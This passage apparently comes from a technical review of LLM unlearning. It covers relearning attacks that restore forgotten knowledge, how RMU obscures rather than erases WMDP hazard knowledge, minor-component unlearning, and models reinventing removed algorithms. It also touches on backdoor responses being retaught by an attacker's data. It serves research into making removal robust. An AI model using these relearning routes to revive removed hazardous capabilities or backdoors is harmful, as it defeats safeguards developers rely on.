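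Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by its side effects and its permanence. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level. Ideally, forgetting is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

The table shows gradient ascent on Yi-6B with 100 requests at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The original model scored 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set. Each cell gives the score after unlearning, then the score after relearning.

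| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | Internal distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8 / 80.8 | 14.4 / 65.2 | 9.6 / 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 65.0 | 11.5 / 1.4 |
| High | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 133.2 / 104.6 |

All three models had collapsed after unlearning, but two recovered fully. The third permanently lost the unlearned material and nearly everything else it had learned. Recovery also depends on the number of unlearning requests. At the high learning rate, six requests lowered accuracy on the forget set to 36.3 percent, and relearning raised it to 70.5 percent. After 100 requests at the same rate, the model could no longer recover.

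The last column is the mean PCA distance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most from one input to another. If a layer's average activation moves by aᵢ along the first of these directions and by bᵢ along the second, then for a model with L layers

distance = (1/L) Σᵢ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

In a two-layer model with shifts of (3, 4) and (0, 1), the layers move by 5 and 1, and the mean distance is 3.

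Xu and colleagues also compare the direction of greatest variation in each layer before and after unlearning. Their second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how a layer arranges a set of inputs relative to one another, and equals 1 if the arrangement is unchanged. Their third, Fisher information, averages the squared gradient for each weight, which shows how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. After relearning, these measures returned close to their original values in reversible cases but not in irreversible ones.

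The distance is useful because it separates the models before anyone retrains them, but it does not provide a general threshold. Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 31.7 and Qwen3-14B from 40.4, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. Anyone checking a repair would first need to calibrate the measure on the same model.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. Combined with gradient difference, it reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8 percent, and later training on unrelated text raised that only to 31.5 percent. In a milder run, training on part of the retain set raised it from 37.8 to 46.9 percent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because they did not retrain these models on the forget set itself. In other experiments, retraining on a tenth of that set had been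 enough to reverse forgetting. The removal also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points.

### How RMU hides knowledge

Newer methods that act on internal activations are also reversible. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed multiple of u:

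L_RMU = Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the activation at token t of the text to forget, and c sets the distance to the target. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. RMU resembles activation steering, but training builds the shift into the weights, and the shift applies mainly to one subject.

The random direction has no special connection to the knowledge to be forgotten. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that adds a chosen direction to the original activation. On questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, a random direction lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 54.4 to 25.6 percent. A direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2 percent and raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. Dang and colleagues think the added vector floods the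 residual stream and obscures the knowledge. If so, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

The relearning results fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that RMU lowered accuracy on their forget set to 48.9 percent while keeping 58.6 percent on the retain set, so the model still worked. Relearning brought the forget-set score back to 79.8 percent. With three other recent methods, the score recovered to between 74.8 and 79.5 percent under the same conditions.

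### Why forgetting is easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of relearning based on which parts of an activation change. They ran PCA on the feed-forward outputs of Llama-3.1-8B and found that a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, while many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly altered the dominant components, and relearning mainly restored them.

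For each component v_k, they measure recovery as

recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

where h_o is the original activation, h_u the activation after unlearning and h_r the activation after relearning. Suppose the original activation is (10, 2), with the dominant component first. Unlearning changes it to (4, 1), and relearning then moves it to (9.4, 1.2). The dominant component has recovered by 5.4 out of 6, or 90 percent, but the minor one by only 0.2 out of 1, or 20 percent. In the experiments, recovery of the dominant components often exceeded 90 percent.

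Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure. Training on any similar text therefore pushes them back in the same direction. Minor components reflect details of individual texts, and the pushes from different examples tend to cancel out. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for recovery after T training steps:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

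Here σ² is the component's original variance and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, it recovers by 95 percent, while a component with a hundredth of the variance recovers by only 3 percent in the same time. The derivation assumes that training changes the model only slightly and that the relearning text resembles the forgotten text, so it explains revival by related text better than revival by unrelated text.

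The mean PCA distance uses only the first two components, which, according to this explanation, relearning restores most easily. A method that mainly changed minor components could therefore make a lasting difference and still have a small mean PCA distance.

### Targeting the minor components

If relearning mainly restores dominant components, changes to the minor ones should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which projects the dominant components out of an activation before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. The dominant components are the direction of the average activation and the largest principal components, a total of 32 directions in the cybersecurity test.

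The test used WMDP-Cyber, the part of the WMDP benchmark closest to programming. It consists of four-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and does not require models to write code. Xiao and colleagues applied unlearning to all the material, retrained the model on 80 percent of it and tested the model on the other 20 percent. The two parts shared as little information as possible, so correct answers after retraining would probably come from knowledge the model had kept. This makes the test better evidence of hidden knowledge than retraining and testing on the same text.

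The table shows accuracy on the held-out questions. MMLU is a general-knowledge test, and guessing would score about 25 percent on either.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 57.6 (no unlearning) | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
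| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |

MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward outputs to point away from their original directions. CIR removes common directions from the gradients before each update. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises for weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss.

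Gradient ascent and NPO, which researchers have also used on code, lost nearly all their effect after relearning. Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking alone helped little. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 percent. Accuracy still rose by 5.7 points during relearning, so part of what the model had known was recoverable.

SAM did slightly better than MCU on this test when combined with the same two methods. But MCU did better on the biology questions and on a set of historical dates, so neither is consistently best. The held-out part of the test also has only about 41 of the full set's 203 questions, so a difference of three points means little.

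The case for MCU is stronger when the models compared start from the same level of forgetting. Xiao and colleagues compared versions with about 24 percent accuracy after unlearning. Relearning raised accuracy to 38.9 percent without MCU and 32.6 percent with it. They also found smaller increases with MCU in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose from 29.0 to 36.4 percent.

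These tests did not compare training on related data with training on unrelated data. The comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that unrelated text would restore less knowledge than the same number of related examples, but they used a different forget set and a model that had collapsed.

### Resistance caused by collapse

A model may regain little of a removed behaviour because the removal was permanent, or for less welcome reasons. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested for these other reasons by measuring where each method changes the model. The TRIAGE diagnostics compare three collections of text: the material to forget, neighbouring material to keep, and general text. For WMDP, the neighbouring material covers harmless biology and computer security.

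TRIAGE uses Fisher information to measure how sensitive the model is to each weight on each collection of text. It then compares the full list of sensitivities before unlearning, F, with the list afterwards, F′:

change = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

If a model had two weights with sensitivities (3, 4) before unlearning and (3, 3) afterwards, the change would be 1/5, or 20 percent. A well-targeted method should change the sensitivities a lot on the forgotten material and little elsewhere.

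Ataee and Triantafillou retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on forgotten material, each by the same small amount. The accuracy figures are in percentage points, averaged over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| State of the model | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged by unlearning | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
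| Damaged in general | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The first three methods had removed almost nothing, so the model had almost nothing to relearn. The last three seemed to resist relearning, but they had also damaged the model's general abilities. On general text, they changed the model's internals by 11 to 15 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for RMU.

RMU was the most precisely targeted method in this test, but relearning raised accuracy by 27.4 points after RMU and by 30.2 points after its variant, Adaptive-RMU. RMU had lowered accuracy by 48 percent of its original value, which is about 29 points if the original model scored around 60 percent, so relearning seems to have reversed nearly all of the removal.

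Small gains after relearning can also be misleading among the working models. DPO had lowered accuracy on the forgotten material by only 9 percent of its original value, so the model had little accuracy to regain. Comparing accuracy after relearning with the original score is more informative than the gain alone.

Gradient difference was the best compromise for deprecated library calls in the study by Liu and colleagues, but on WMDP it made the model collapse. The effect of unlearning depends on the data and settings as well as on the loss, so both the collapse and the resistance to relearning seen on WMDP may not carry over to a code model unlearning deprecated calls.

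### Working out a forgotten algorithm

A model can also recover removed behaviour by reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They removed each algorithm separately from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

They first trained the model to decline conceptual questions about the algorithm, then used reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and a second language model gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The training signal for an answer with reward r was

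A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four earned the reward, it received a signal of about 1.73 and the other three received −0.58 each. If no answer earned the reward, there was no signal, so the model first had to learn to decline.

The training questions did not include programming tasks. After unlearning, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the missing algorithm or a variant of it, with a time limit that ruled out slower solutions. The model could run Python code and revise failed attempts using feedback from a second copy of itself. The researchers tested each algorithm with eight versions of the problem and 128 attempts at each level of help. The first level gave no hint, the next described the general idea, and the last explained the algorithm step by step.

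The table gives the average success rate and then the share of algorithms the model solved at least once, both in percent.

| Model | No hint | General idea | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 / 50 | 38.8 / 65 | 72.5 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 / 30 | 13.3 / 45 | 46.6 / 80 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 / 55 | 40.5 / 70 | 73.2 / 100 |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. The simpler ones came back most often. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, in 96 percent of attempts. No model found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without a hint.

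After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm in its answers to the test questions, yet it could almost always write a working solution. A developer who only asked it to explain the algorithm would have concluded that the removal was complete.

It is hard to tell how much of this was real reinvention. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not guarantee removal. The models had learned only to avoid explaining the algorithms, so they may have kept the ability to write them as code. Dijkstra's algorithm, the paper's main example, was the one the models forgot least. The three models still revealed something about it in 18 to 28 percent of answers, and without a hint they solved the problems based on it in 9 to 88 percent of attempts.

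Weaker coding may also have contributed to some failures, such as the failure to recover the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning tasks at the lowest total cost. Gemma's score on a separate coding benchmark fell from 71.8 percent to an average of 65.8 percent after unlearning, and to 51.9 percent in the version that had unlearned that algorithm.

An algorithm's name seems to help models recall it, but they can usually reach the same solution without the name. When Zhao and colleagues prevented four reasoning models from writing tokens related to the name, without changing any weights, average success fell by 23.2 points. But the models still solved 92.5 percent of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8 percent before.

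Feedback raised the share of attempts in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered a removed algorithm, from 20.5 percent without feedback to 30.1 percent with its own feedback and 36.6 percent with feedback from a stronger model. The model recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases, so feedback did not help it recover additional ones. Larger models would probably recover more.

### What a model can and cannot work out

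A model can work out a removed algorithm again by reasoning, because the problem limits the possible answers. It can test an idea, see that it is too slow and try another. Reasoning does not help it recover a random key. If a key has 20 characters, each chosen at random from 64, there are about 10³⁶ possibilities, and knowing how the program works does not make any of them more likely. The model can produce the right key only if its weights or the prompt still contain information about it.

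Other private data is less secure. An email address often combines a person's name with an employer's domain, so a model may reconstruct it even after unlearning the exact string. The same is true of a password made from ordinary words. A copied file falls between the two cases, because a model may write a program that does the same job but is unlikely to reproduce several hundred lines word for word by reasoning alone.

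Insecure patterns are the easiest behaviours for a model to rebuild. A model that no longer tends to choose SHA-1 must still be able to recognise it when a user asks why old code is unsafe. It can also call other hash functions, so writing the insecure version takes very little reasoning. The same applies to outdated library calls, especially if the surrounding code contains another example. A realistic aim for these patterns is to change the model's default behaviour, since the knowledge needed for the old behaviour is also useful.

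### Later fine-tuning of repaired code models

Researchers have run relearning tests on several loss functions used on code, but mostly with material other than code. The table lists the tests by Xu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou, as well as two methods whose developers report no such test.

| Method | Use on code | Evidence from further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Secrets, copied files, outdated calls | Abstracts and GitHub code; WMDP |
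| Gradient difference | Outdated calls | Abstracts and GitHub code; WMDP |
| NPO | Copied files, outdated calls | Abstracts and GitHub code; WMDP |
| Random labels | Outdated calls | Abstracts and GitHub code |
| DPO, SimNPO | Copied files, outdated calls | WMDP |
| CodeEraser | Secrets | None reported by its developers |
| GoodVibe | Insecure code | None reported by its developers |

Xu and colleagues do not give separate results for GitHub code. None of the three studies used a specialised code model or tested PROD, AdaLoRA-L, Output Vector Editing or NEEDLE. PROD's prefix test puts more of a copied file in the prompt but leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not show whether removed behaviour returns after the weights change.

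The form of an edit gives some idea of how later training could affect it. Full fine-tuning can change the output vectors that a method such as MINT has patched. LoRA doesn't change those vectors, but the matrices it adds can cancel the edit's effect, so the edit may stop working even though the patched values are still in the weights.

Projection has the same weakness. It leaves an output matrix W′ with vᵀW′ = 0 for the removed direction v. If fine-tuning then adds a change ΔW,

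vᵀ(W′ + ΔW) = vᵀΔW

and the layer can write along v again unless ΔW also avoids that direction. This does not mean that a backdoor will return. Ordinary training data without the trigger gives the model little reason to rebuild the planted response. Data that still contains the attacker's examples could teach it again.

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so later training has no edit to undo. However, that training may change what directions in the activations represent. A vector that encouraged secure code in the original model could then have less effect or disturb something else, so developers would need to test it again and perhaps calculate a new one.

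A useful test for code models would copy what ordinary users do, such as fine-tuning on a company's repository. Suppose a repaired model writes an outdated call in 4 percent of completions before this fine-tuning and 20 percent after it. The old behaviour could have returned, or the model could have learned it again from the repository. To find out which, researchers would need to give the same training to a control model that had never learned the call. If the control also reached about 20 percent, the repository would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 5 percent, the repaired model had probably kept much of what it was supposed to forget.
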